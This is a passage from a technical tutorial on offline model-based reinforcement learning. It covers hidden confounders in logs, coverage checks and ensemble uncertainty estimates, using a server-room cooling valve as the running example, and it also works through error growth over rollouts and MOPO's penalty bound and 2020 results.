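Deleting every overheating episode from the server-room log would be risky, because the planner would then avoid overheating only if the uncertainty estimate were high wherever overheating begins.

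The survival instinct also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, since a method can do well without using the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as well as the true ones, to separate the effect of the survival instinct from that of the reward.

### Unrecorded reasons for actions

Doctors and operators often act on information they do not record. An unrecorded factor that affects both the action and the outcome is a *hidden confounder*, and it can make a helpful action look harmful.

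Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, which doctors can see at the bedside but do not record. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% among severe cases and from 90% to 95% among mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. In the log, 63.5% of treated patients survive, against 86% of untreated patients. A model trained on this log would predict that the drug lowers survival, although giving it to everyone rather than no one would raise overall survival from 70% to 77.5%. Coverage is excellent, because half the patients received the drug. More records would only make the wrong estimate more precise, and the members of an ensemble trained on them would agree on it.

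The log also fits a different hospital, in which all patients are alike and the drug really reduces survival from 86% to 63.5%. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023) call such alternatives "compatible worlds" in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*. They call the variation in a policy's estimated value between these worlds *delphic uncertainty*. It is separate from epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains even with infinite data and no randomness.

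To estimate it, Pace and colleagues train several models that all fit the log but make different assumptions about the hidden factor. They then subtract a penalty proportional to the variance of the models' value estimates. They report improved policies on a sepsis-treatment benchmark and on health records. The penalty limits the damage but doesn't help determine which world is real. In the hospital example, giving nobody the drug has the better worst case, 70% survival against 63.5%, so a pessimistic method would withhold a drug that may help everyone. The estimate also covers only the worlds the chosen models can represent.

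Other methods bring in outside information. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses synthetic tasks, including one on drug doses for patients with unrecorded sensitivities. In these tasks, even a noisy recorded proxy for the hidden factor was enough to correct the learning. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) computes bounds on a policy's value, given a limit on how strong the confounding can be. Someone has to choose that limit, because the log does not contain it. In a test on stroke-trial data with blood pressure deliberately removed, the method was stable for suitable limits but did worse when the limit was very small.

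The log may also omit the purpose of an action. For example, doctors stop many treatments when they move a dying patient to comfort care. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, warn that a policy learned without adequate adjustment may stop treatments in the same way and make unsafe recommendations.

Even the recorded action can be wrong. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), motivated by sepsis records, addresses gaps between recorded and true actions. The equivalent in the server room is a valve stuck at 30% when the log shows 40%.

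The best way to find hidden reasons is to ask the operators what they look at before they move the valve. If they open it wide whenever they know a heavy computing job is about to start, the log will contain many wide openings followed by rising temperatures. Adding the job schedule to the state would fix this.

### Missing failures, changed systems and tampering

Logs from careful operators contain few failures. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that passes through ten states as it wears out. A cautious owner replaces it early, so the log has little data on the worst states, however many machines it includes. A risk-tolerant owner's log would have gaps elsewhere. Staff may also have deleted failures as "bad data", or a safety system may have stopped the recording just before them. The designer should therefore find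 out how each record ended. If they treat a cut-off record as an ordinary ending, the model may not capture the danger that caused the cut-off.

The system may also have changed since the log ended, and testing the model on held-out entries from last year will not reveal this. Predicting this week's temperatures while the existing controller runs is a better test, and it requires no new trial. If the errors are larger than on last year's data, something has probably changed. This test covers only the actions that the existing controller takes.

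Liao and colleagues point out that changed systems, hidden confounders and thin coverage often occur together. Their method combines logs from several sources, but it requires assumptions about which parts of the system are the same in every source.

Finally, somebody may have altered the records. A few false entries can matter a great deal where the log has little data, because the model has little else to fit there. If the false entries agree with each other, the models in the ensemble may agree too, and the uncertainty estimate will be low. Li and colleagues say that specialised methods perform well when the corruption is small. Their own finding does not extend to false temperatures, because they changed only the rewards and left the next states intact. The practical defences are to restrict who can edit the log, keep its history, and compare it with independent records such as electricity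 meter readings.

### Checks on a real log

The simplest check is an action histogram for each kind of state. The designer divides the log into bands of server load and room temperature, plots the valve openings in each band, and marks what the candidate policy would do. A single histogram for the whole log can mislead, because all the 20% openings may come from cold nights. It helps to count separate days as well as entries, because six hundred entries at 20% cover only 50 hours, which might be one cold weekend.

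With more variables, the bands contain too few entries, so the designer can instead put the variables on a common scale and measure the distance from each proposed state and action to its nearest neighbours in the log. To see what counts as far, the designer computes the same distance for logged entries, comparing each one only with entries from other days. If 99% of those distances are below 0.4 and a proposed state and action are at 1.5, the log does not cover them. The check is weaker for a plant with about 100 state and action variables, because distances tend to become similar and irrelevant sensors count as much as important ones.

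A third check is to fit a model of the behaviour policy and compute the probability density it gives to the proposed action. A density near zero means the operators hardly ever took that action in similar states. But the fitted model also extrapolates, and may give a high density to an action in a state unlike any in the log. The designer should also check how far the state is from those in the log.

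All three checks need the states that the candidate policy would visit, which nobody has observed. Checking only logged states tests just the policy's first step. Once there is a dynamics model, the designer can generate later states with rollouts, but those states are only as reliable as the model. The most useful result is how soon the rollouts reach states the log doesn't cover, since logged data supports the predictions up to that point.

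Failures should be counted separately, by incident, and listed with the actions that preceded each one. A count of zero is weak evidence of safety. If 300 independent hot afternoons passed without overheating, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% per afternoon, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the way the operators ran the room. If they never set the opening below 30% on those afternoons, the simplest precaution is to forbid lower openings in such conditions, whatever the model predicts.

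## Train the dynamics model and estimate its uncertainty

Fitting a dynamics model to the server-room log is easier than estimating the uncertainty of each prediction. The estimate needs to be large whenever the prediction is badly wrong, including at valve openings the operators rarely used.

### A network that predicts a range

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual design in a method called PETS. Each neural network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every state variable, which define a Gaussian (normal) distribution over its next value. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO, which uses the same kind of network but also predicts the reward. Both methods learn online. MOPO is essentially an offline version of MBPO with a penalty on uncertainty.

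Training makes the logged outcomes as likely as possible under the predicted distributions. For a single variable, this means minimising

loss = Σ [ (s′ − μ(s, a))² / σ²(s, a) + ln σ²(s, a) ]

over all log entries, where s′ is the value that actually followed. With several variables, the usual version adds up the same expression for each one. Suppose the prediction is wrong by 0.5 °C. With σ = 0.1 the loss for that entry is 20.4, because the error is five times the stated spread. With σ = 2 it is 1.4, because the second term grows with σ. The loss is lowest, at −0.4, when σ equals the error.

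σ therefore settles near the typical size of the errors where the log has many similar entries. In the server room, those errors come mostly from the fluctuating load, so σ measures noise. In a system without randomness, they can only come from the network's imperfect fit. The loss does not determine σ where the log has no entries, and Chua and colleagues warn that σ is arbitrary there.

A Gaussian also has only one peak. If the valve sometimes sticks, so the room either cools by 1 °C or not at all, the network will predict a drop of about half a degree, which never happens.

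Kidambi and colleagues put all inputs on a common scale and train the network to predict the change in state rather than the next state. Predicting the change suits a room whose temperature hardly changes in five minutes.

### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble of networks can show how much a prediction depends on chance in training, which a single network cannot. Networks that fit the log equally well may still make different predictions where the log has little data. Chua and colleagues found five networks sufficient in all their experiments. They trained each one on its own *bootstrap* sample, drawing N entries at random, with replacement, from a log of N entries. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct entries in the log. Kidambi and colleagues trained four networks on the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples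 for each.

For the server room, drawing whole days would be better than drawing single entries. Consecutive readings are nearly identical, so drawing single entries would give all the networks almost the same data to learn from.

MBPO trains seven networks and keeps the five that predict best on held-out data, and many later methods copied this. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the MBPO paper gives no reason for these numbers. MOPO simulates with the best five networks but uses all seven to compute the penalty.

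MBPO picks a network at random for each step of a rollout. One version of PETS does the same, and another keeps one network for the whole rollout. Keeping the same network better matches a room whose physics doesn't change from step to step. It also lets you separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because the spread among rollouts from one network reflects noise, while differences between networks reflect lack of data.

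### How errors grow over a rollout

After its first step, a rollout makes each prediction from a state that is already slightly wrong. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the resulting error using the *Lipschitz constant* L, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two states under the same action. If every one-step error is at most ε, then in the version that *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves, the error after k steps is at most

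ε · (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

| Factor per step | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0.9 | 6.5 ε | 10 ε |
| L = 1 | 10 ε | 100 ε |
| L = 1.1 | 16 ε | 138,000 ε |

If errors grow by 10% a step, a one-step error of 0.05 °C can become 0.8 °C after ten steps, or 50 minutes. After 100 steps the bound is about 6,900 °C, which is too large to be useful. With the valve held still, a real room tends to settle at some temperature, so differences shrink and L is below 1. If L is 0.9, a one-step error of 0.05 °C never grows beyond 0.5 °C. Systems that amplify small differences, such as a robot about to lose its balance, are much harder to simulate for long.

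Some versions of the bound use the L of the real system, which is unknown. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) and *SJEPA* (2026) use the L of the learned model, which an engineer can estimate by perturbing the model's inputs. Every version assumes that ε holds everywhere the rollout goes. Low error on held-out log entries does not establish this for a policy that goes outside the logged data.

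Janner and colleagues keep rollouts short and start them from logged states, so errors have few steps to grow. Their first bound implied that the best rollout length was zero, meaning the model was never worth using. They then measured how a model's error grew as the policy moved away from the one that collected the data. The error grew more slowly for models trained on more data. Under a bound that accounts for this, short rollouts are better than none if the model is accurate enough.

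In 2021, Lu and colleagues found that errors in simulated rollouts often came in spikes, after which the rollout could return to states the model predicted well. Longer rollouts made a spike more likely, but the error did not always grow steadily. Their method penalized uncertainty and used rollouts of 20 steps, compared with at most five in MOPO. It scored 43% higher than MOPO on average across simulated walking and running tasks. This result shows that long rollouts can improve performance if the uncertainty estimate detects the spikes.

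### Training over one step or several

The loss above measures the error of predictions made from true logged states, but only the first step of a rollout starts from such a state. Janner and colleagues mention two remedies from earlier work: training the model on its own outputs, so that it learns to correct its errors, and predicting many steps ahead directly.

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposes a model that takes a state and a sequence of h actions and predicts the state h steps later, without feeding its own predictions back in. The paper bounds the error in a policy's predicted value over H steps by a sum of two terms. The first is the same for one-step and multi-step models. The second grows with H(H − 1)/2 for a one-step model but only with H − 1 for a multi-step model. For 20 steps, these factors are 190 and 19. The multi-step model also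 predicted better than the one-step model in a simulated moon-landing task.

Direct prediction has a drawback too, because the state far ahead is a more complicated function of the inputs. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) concludes that direct prediction has the better bound only if its error grows more slowly with distance than the rollout bound does. Where L is below 1, as in a room that settles, any advantage has to be shown by experiment.

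Direct prediction also needs more coverage. Even if the valve had only three settings, there would be 59,049 different sequences of ten actions, and a year's log of 105,000 entries would contain fewer than two examples of each on average. In practice, operators repeat a few sequences, and a planner searching for better ones will try others. A one-step model needs the log to cover only the individual steps, so it is usually the better choice when coverage is narrow.

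### Hold out whole episodes

Yu and colleagues chose their best five networks by error on 1,000 held-out transitions. Such a test would be too easy for the server room. If the designer holds out the entry for 14:05 on a Tuesday and trains on those for 14:00 and 14:10, a network can score well by memorizing that afternoon. Holding out whole days, or whole episodes in a task that has them, removes these near-copies from the training data. It also leaves the unbroken sequences needed for testing longer predictions.

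To run that test, the designer starts the model from a held-out state, feeds in the valve openings the operators used, and compares the predictions with the recorded temperatures after one step, an hour and two hours. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* tested its models this way on each new episode before training on it. *SJEPA* argues for a separate test because an accurate one-step model can still diverge when its predictions are fed back in.

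Even this test uses only actions the operators chose, so it cannot measure how accurate the model is under a new policy. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that the models with the best held-out scores did not always produce the best policies. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) trained 150 candidate models per task to show the limits of choosing a model by validation error. The designer can make the test somewhat harder by holding out the shifts of an operator who handled the valve differently from the others.

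### Turning an ensemble into one number

A planner needs a single uncertainty estimate u(s, a) for each state and action, and methods compute it from the same networks in different ways. Yu and colleagues used the largest variance that any network predicts, and Kidambi and colleagues used the largest distance between two networks' mean predictions. The ensemble standard deviation is the spread of the networks' predictions combined into one distribution. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Images with Latent Space Models* (Rafailov, Yu and colleagues, 2020) sampled a next state from one network and measured how much the networks disagreed about its log-likelihood. The leave-one-out divergence compares one randomly chosen network's prediction with a Gaussian that summarises the others, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another.

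Suppose five networks predict the server-room temperature for two valve openings. At 40%, which the log covers well, the means are 23.9, 24.0, 24.0, 24.0 and 24.1 °C, and every σ is 0.3 °C. At 10%, which the log does not include, the means are 24.0, 24.5, 25.5, 26.5 and 27.0 °C, and every σ happens to be 0.1 °C.

| Estimate | Formula | What it measures | At 40% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance | maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ‖ | Noise, and poor fit within the log | 0.09 | 0.01 |
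| Largest pairwise difference | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | Lack of data | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | √(average of σᵢ² + variance of μᵢ) | Both | 0.31 | 1.14 |
| Log-likelihood variance | Varᵢ [ln Pᵢ(s′ given s, a)] | Lack of data relative to noise | 0.0007 | 1,800 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | KL(Pᵢ ‖ P₋ᵢ) | Lack of data relative to noise | 0.001–0.09 | 2.0–3.7 |

Network i predicts the distribution Pᵢ, with mean μᵢ and variances Σᵢ, and P₋ᵢ summarises the other networks. The log-likelihood figures use sampled temperatures of 24.0 °C and 25.5 °C. The divergence is given as a range because it depends on which network is left out.

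The largest predicted variance ranks the two settings the wrong way round, so a penalty based on it would favour the unfamiliar one.

The log-likelihood variance ranks them correctly here, but it depends heavily on σ. If every σ at 10% were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the estimate would fall to a sixteenth of its size, even though the means would disagree just as much.

The ensemble standard deviation also includes noise. If the planner should avoid only actions that the log doesn't cover, the designer can drop the average of σᵢ² and keep the variance of the means. This lowers the standard deviation at 40% from 0.31 °C to 0.06 °C and hardly changes it at 10%.

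### How well the estimates follow the real error

Lu and colleagues compared these estimates on simulated robots from D4RL, a widely used set of offline benchmarks. The main tests used HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Hopper (a one-legged jumper). The logs came from policies ranging from random to expert.

In their "transfer" test, they trained an ensemble on one log and computed its uncertainty on logs that other policies produced with the same robot. They could compare each uncertainty estimate with the squared error of the prediction because those logs contain the true next states.

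To examine model exploitation directly, their "true model-based" test trained policies inside the learned model without any penalty and selected the five whose return the model overestimated most. They recorded the uncertainty at every step of these policies' rollouts, then loaded each simulated state and action into the real simulator to get the true next state. This requires putting the system into any state on demand, which no one could do with a server room.

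The figures below are rank correlations between the estimated uncertainty and the true error of each prediction. A value of 1 means the predictions fall in the same order by either measure, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other policies' logs | HalfCheetah, exploiting rollouts | Hopper, other policies' logs | Hopper, exploiting rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
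| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out divergence | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best or tied for best in every column. On HalfCheetah, its correlation fell from 0.82 on other policies' logs to 0.61 on the rollouts that exploited the model. The correlation did not drop on Hopper, so exploitation does not always weaken it, but a high correlation on other policies' logs does not guarantee a high one under exploitation. A correlation also describes all steps together, while a planner searches for the exceptional steps where the estimate is low and the error is large.

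The Pearson correlations, which also depend on the sizes of the errors, were lower, between 0.52 and 0.64 for the ensemble standard deviation. This matters for a penalty because the amount it subtracts depends on the size of the estimate, not only its rank.

The largest predicted variance did surprisingly well for a measure of noise, probably because these simulators have no randomness, so a network's σ reflects its poor fit. In a server room with a fluctuating load, σ would mostly reflect the load fluctuations. Lu and colleagues note that offline model-based research had so far used only deterministic systems, so their ranking of the estimates may not carry over to noisy ones.

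They also tested how well the estimates flag the largest errors. For the worst 10% of errors, the ensemble standard deviation had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen step from that group had a 90% chance of a higher estimate than a randomly chosen other step. For the worst 1%, the area was 0.93, but the average precision, roughly the share of flagged steps that are flagged correctly, was only 0.25. Chance would give 0.01, so the estimates are useful for finding these errors, but most of the steps they flag are false alarms.

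When the task was to detect the 10% of steps farthest from the log, the area fell from 0.90 to 0.79, so uncertainty tracked the model's error more closely than it tracked distance from the data. Lu and colleagues suggest this may be an advantage, because a policy can learn from unfamiliar states that the model still predicts correctly. They could check those predictions in the simulator, but someone with only a log cannot tell whether low uncertainty far from the data means that the networks have generalised well or that they share the same mistake.

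Adding networks did not always help, and the best number varied with the robot, the log and the uncertainty estimate. Estimates that take a maximum over the networks tend to rise as networks are added, so a penalty strength chosen for five networks may be too high for ten. The ensemble standard deviation changed least, which is another reason to make it the default where noise is small.

### Alternatives to ensembles

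Ensembles are still the standard choice. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which brings many offline methods into one framework, describes its model-based methods in terms of the same ensembles and penalties as MOPO and MOReL. Alternatives to ensembles address particular weaknesses.

A *Gaussian process* predicts by comparing a new input with every logged one, and with common settings its uncertainty rises as the input moves away from the data. It learns well from small logs. Chua and colleagues explain that it works poorly with many variables, and that its usual assumption of smoothness is a poor fit for abrupt changes such as a robot's foot striking the ground. An exact Gaussian process for the server room's 105,000 entries would need a table of 11 billion comparisons, so the designer would have to use a few thousand selected entries or an approximation. This approach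 is reasonable for one valve and a few sensors, but not for a plant with about 100 variables.

*Nearest-neighbour* methods use the distance to the closest log entries as the uncertainty. *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that this distance can bound the model's error. In the simplest version of the bound, the error at a new point is at most the error at the nearest entry plus the distance times the maximum rate at which the error can change. If the nearest entry is at 20% with an error of 0.05 °C, and the error changes by at most 0.1 °C per percentage point, the error at 10% is at most 1.05 °C.

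The designer can estimate the constant from pairs of log entries, but only for the region the log covers. In a room where the flow collapses below 20%, the estimate would be far too low.

Distance also suits planners that improve a plan by following gradients. Suh and colleagues show that reducing the distance leads such a planner back to the data, while ensemble disagreement can have false low points away from the data, where the networks' predictions happen to agree. In their task of swinging up a pole on a cart, planning with an ensemble worked better with random search than with gradients, which they attribute to these false low points. Computing the distance to every entry is slow, so their method trains a network to predict the gradient directly. The method is then practical for large problems but loses the exact guarantees.

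Ordinary distance is also the same for all changes of the same size, even though moving the valve from 5% to 15% may change the room far more than moving it from 70% to 80%. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, learn a metric in which two points are far apart if the predicted next state changes a lot on the way from one to the other. On robot control and simulated driving, they report better policies than with ensemble penalties. But the metric comes from the learned model, so if the model wrongly predicts that little changes between 20% and 5%, the metric will put 5% close to the log.

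Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, train a diffusion model to restore logged actions after adding noise to them. They treat an action as out-of-distribution if the model's error in restoring it exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the log. This works well when the log mixes different habits. If the day shift keeps the valve near 30% and the night shift near 70%, a single Gaussian fitted to both is centred on 50%, which neither shift used, while a diffusion model can represent the two groups separately.

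Restoration error measures how unusual an action is, not how wrong the dynamics model is about it. Wang and colleagues use a separate dynamics model to decide which unusual actions to encourage. An action gets a bonus if its predicted next state resembles states in the log and has at least as high a value as the state reached by the best familiar action. They report better or comparable benchmark results, especially on logs of poor behaviour. The rule is risky for safety, though, because the dynamics model can be wrong. If it wrongly predicts that the room stays at 24 °C with the valve at 10%, the next state looks familiar, and the action may get a bonus even though it overheats the servers.

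Benechehab and colleagues question whether an ensemble is necessary. Their *autoregressive* model predicts the state variables one after another, each conditioned on those before it, so it can learn how they depend on each other. On Hopper, they used the model's predicted σ as the penalty and compared the results with those from an ensemble, on a scale from 0 for an untrained policy to 100 for a fully trained one.

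| Log | Autoregressive model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 31 | 32 |
| Half-trained policy | 67 | 14 |
| All data from training up to that point | 71 | 29 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 64 | 32 |

The autoregressive model's one-step uncertainty estimates were also more accurate. The ensemble's estimates were too large, apparently because disagreement between the means was added to variances that already matched the errors. But over ten steps on the random policy's log, the autoregressive model explained only 50% of the variation in the states, against 94% for the ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that this did little harm because their policies learned from one simulated step at a time. It would matter more for a planner that compares two-hour valve schedules.

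The evidence also comes from only one simulated robot, Hopper, with three training runs per result, and the best policy was selected by its real return. Because Hopper has no randomness, the test does not show how a single model would separate noise from lack of data.

An ensemble that predicts whole camera images needs a lot of memory and computing time. Rafailov and colleagues instead compress each image into a short list of numbers, a *latent state*, and train an ensemble to predict only the next latent state. All the networks share the same image encoder, and each training step uses one randomly chosen network, so the ensemble takes little more computation to train than a single model. With this method, a real robot learned to close a drawer from an existing log. However, if the encoder gives an unfamiliar scene nearly the same latent state as a familiar one, the networks' predictions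 may agree even though the training data contained nothing like that scene.

The 2026 analyses in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* and *SJEPA* apply the same growth bounds to latent states, but latent errors are hard to interpret because an error of 0.1 has no fixed meaning in degrees or centimetres. If a controller has a temperature limit, its designer should also decode the predictions and measure their errors in degrees.

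## Make the planner avoid actions the model knows little about

Once every state-action pair has an uncertainty estimate u(s, a), the designer can change what the planner looks for. MOPO subtracts a multiple of u from the reward. MOReL ends a rollout as soon as the model becomes too uncertain. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) presents a third method, MBOP, which searches among plans built from actions the operators would probably have taken. The proofs for MOPO and MOReL hold only if the uncertainty estimate never understates the model's error.

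### A choice between two valve settings

In another example, a valve feeds raw material into a heated tank. Opening it wider yields more product and so a higher reward. Five models predict the tank's temperature a few minutes ahead. The log has many entries with the valve 50% open and none with it 90% open.

| Opening | Predicted temperatures (°C) | Mean | Standard deviation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
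| 50% | 70.0, 70.2, 69.9, 70.1, 69.8 | 70.0 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 64, 70, 76, 67, 73 | 70.0 | 4.24 | 1.6 |

A planner that uses only the mean prediction predicts 70 °C for both openings and picks 90%. If u is the standard deviation, the penalised reward is 1.0 − 0.14λ for the 50% opening and 1.6 − 4.24λ for the 90% opening. These are equal when λ is 0.6/4.10, or about 0.15. At λ = 0.1 the planner still picks 90% (1.18 against 0.99), but at λ = 0.2 it picks 50% (0.97 against 0.75).

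In this example, λ is measured in reward per degree. If the engineers had recorded the temperatures in Fahrenheit, the standard deviations would be 1.8 times as large and the choice would flip at a λ of about 0.08. A value of λ from another plant is therefore of little use unless both plants scale their variables the same way.

The penalty works here because the models' predictions differ at 90%. If all five had predicted about 70 °C there, with the same small spread as at 50%, no value of λ would have changed the choice, even if the tank would actually have boiled over.

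### From model error to lost return

Yu and colleagues derived the penalty from a bound on how far a policy's return in the model can be from its true return. Let η(π) be the expected return of policy π on the real system and η̂(π) its expected return in the learned model. For now, we assume that the planner is given the reward function, so the model can only be wrong about the next state.

The first step is the *telescoping lemma*. Imagine running the policy in the model for j steps and on the real system from then on, and let Wⱼ be the expected return. W₀ is then the true return, and Wⱼ approaches the model's return as j grows. The difference between the two is

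η̂(π) − η(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

because all the terms in between cancel. Wⱼ and Wⱼ₊₁ differ in only one transition, which comes from the real system in the first case and from the model in the second. Everything before it is the same simulation, and everything after it happens on the real system. The effect of that transition is

G(s, a) = E[V(s′) if the model picks s′] − E[V(s′) if the real system picks s′]

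where V(s′) is the true expected return from s′ onwards. Suppose the model predicts 24 °C, the room actually reaches 25 °C, and the return from 25 °C is 3 lower. Then G is 3, and the model has overestimated this step by that amount. Adding up all the steps, with discounting, gives

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ · E[ G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + … ]

This equation is exact. The average is over states the policy visits in the model, which the planner can simulate, rather than states the policy would visit in reality.

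Nobody knows V, so the second step replaces G with something that depends only on the model's error. The *total variation distance* D between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, V lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). Misplacing a share D of the probability can therefore change the expected value of V by at most

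|G(s, a)| ≤ D(s, a) · r_max / (1 − γ)

If rewards can be anywhere between −r_max and r_max, the range of V doubles, and so does this limit.

The third step assumes that u(s, a) is at least as large as D(s, a) for every state and action. Setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) then makes the penalty λu at least as large as the error γ|G| at every step. Let ε(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that the policy meets in the model:

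ε(π) = E[ u(s₀, a₀) + γu(s₁, a₁) + γ²u(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The return with the penalised reward r − λu is η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε(π), and it is never above the true return η(π).

The last step is the paper's main theorem. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and π any other policy. Then

η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂) ≥ η̃(π) = η̂(π) − λε(π) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

The first inequality holds because the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return, and the second because π̂ maximises the penalised return. The last holds because the model underestimates π's return by at most λε(π). The penalty subtracts another λε(π), which gives the factor of 2.

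Suppose λ is 99, and the operators' policy has a true return of 60 and a total uncertainty of 0.02. The theorem then guarantees that the learned policy has a return of at least 60 − 4 = 56. Applying the theorem to a better policy, with a return of 80 but a total uncertainty of 0.3, guarantees only 80 − 59 = 21. Both bounds hold, so the higher one is the stronger guarantee. As with other pessimistic methods, neither bound includes the uncertainty along the learned policy's own path.

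In practice the model often has to predict rewards as well. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the telescoping argument assumes a shared reward function, whereas the algorithms learn the reward together with the dynamics. Yu and colleagues suggest treating the reward as part of the next state, so that u must also account for reward error. If the reward is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is 0.99, this adds at most 1 to the error in the return. Errors in the dynamics can add far more, because one wrong transition affects everything after it.

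### How weak the guarantee can be

Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 and let γ be 0.99. The highest possible return is 100, and λ is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Suppose the total variation error is 0.01 at every step and u equals it exactly. Every policy then has a total uncertainty of 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the theorem guarantees that the learned policy's return is at most 2 × 99 × 1 = 198 below the best policy's. Returns can't differ by more than 100, so this guarantees nothing. The penalty also doesn't affect which policy is chosen, because it lowers every policy's return by 99.

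If the server room's temperature varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C and the model has the noise right, an error of only 0.0075 °C in the predicted mean produces a total variation error of 0.01. Even 900 comparable log entries leave a standard error larger than that, 0.01 °C. To guarantee a loss of at most 10, the total variation error would have to be about 0.0005, which corresponds to an error in the mean of less than a thousandth of a degree. In a system without randomness, the total variation distance is 1 whenever a deterministic prediction is not exactly right.

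Part of the weakness comes from the algebra. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual argument misplaces another share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They track the share that the model and the real system still have in common, which is at least (1 − D)ᵗ after t steps. With known rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible error in one policy's return is then

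1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − D))

For γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, this bound is 49.7, compared with 99 for the older one. A policy planned in the model without a penalty can be worse than the best policy by at most twice the newer bound, or 99.5 out of 100.

The 49.7 cannot be improved. Lobel and Parr give an example with two states, one with a reward of 1 at every step and one with no reward. The real system always stays in the first state, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of moving permanently to the second. That 1% error lowers the predicted return to about 50, while the true return is 100.

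A different measure of error can give a much better guarantee. Yu and colleagues derive a version of the theorem that uses the Wasserstein distance, which takes account of how far apart the predictions are. Suppose a difference of 1 °C never changes the true value V by more than 5, and the model's predictions are off by 0.01 °C at every step. Then λ becomes 0.99 × 5, or about 5, and the loss is guaranteed to be at most about 10. But the designer would have to know a limit on how steeply V can change, and Yu and colleagues say such a limit is generally impossible to verify. In a room where the servers shut down at a fixed temperature, for example, V may drop sharply within a tenth of a degree.

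### A heuristic in place of the bound

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls a u that meets the proof's condition an "error oracle". Nobody has one for a neural network. The first inequality in the proof, η(π̂) ≥ η̃(π̂), depends on u along the path of the learned policy. The planner tends to choose actions where u is too small, so an estimate that is right almost everywhere can still fail on that path.

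Yu and colleagues state that their own estimator, the largest predicted variance, "lacks theoretical guarantees". They also let the user choose λ instead of deriving it from γ and r_max, and used values between 0.5 and 5 on the standard benchmarks. These values can't be compared with the 99 above because u is now in different units, but they show how much the program differs from the method the theorem covers.

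Later descriptions often blur this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods is typically disagreement within an ensemble. According to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), different researchers have interpreted the penalty as aleatoric, epistemic or both. Anyone who reuses MOPO code should check which u it computes, especially for a noisy system.

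### MOPO's results in 2020

The best results came from tasks that differed from the one in the log. In one, Yu and colleagues took a log of a simulated two-legged robot learning to run and recalculated the rewards so that jumping was rewarded too. The best logged episode scored 1,809 on the new reward, and the average episode scored −1,023. MOPO reached 4,017, while none of the model-free methods they tried got beyond 1,070. Without the penalty, the same program averaged −981, and its results varied enormously between runs. Because the robot was simulated, they could also use the model's true error as the penalty. That version scored 3,819, so on this task the heuristic penalty did as well as perfect knowledge of the error.

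A second test shows the limits of this ability. The log came from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new task was to run at an angle.

| Angle | Best logged episode | Average logged episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2,312 | 867 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 3,169 | 1,106 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 1,954 | 847 | 841 |
| 90° | 839 | −902 | −503 |

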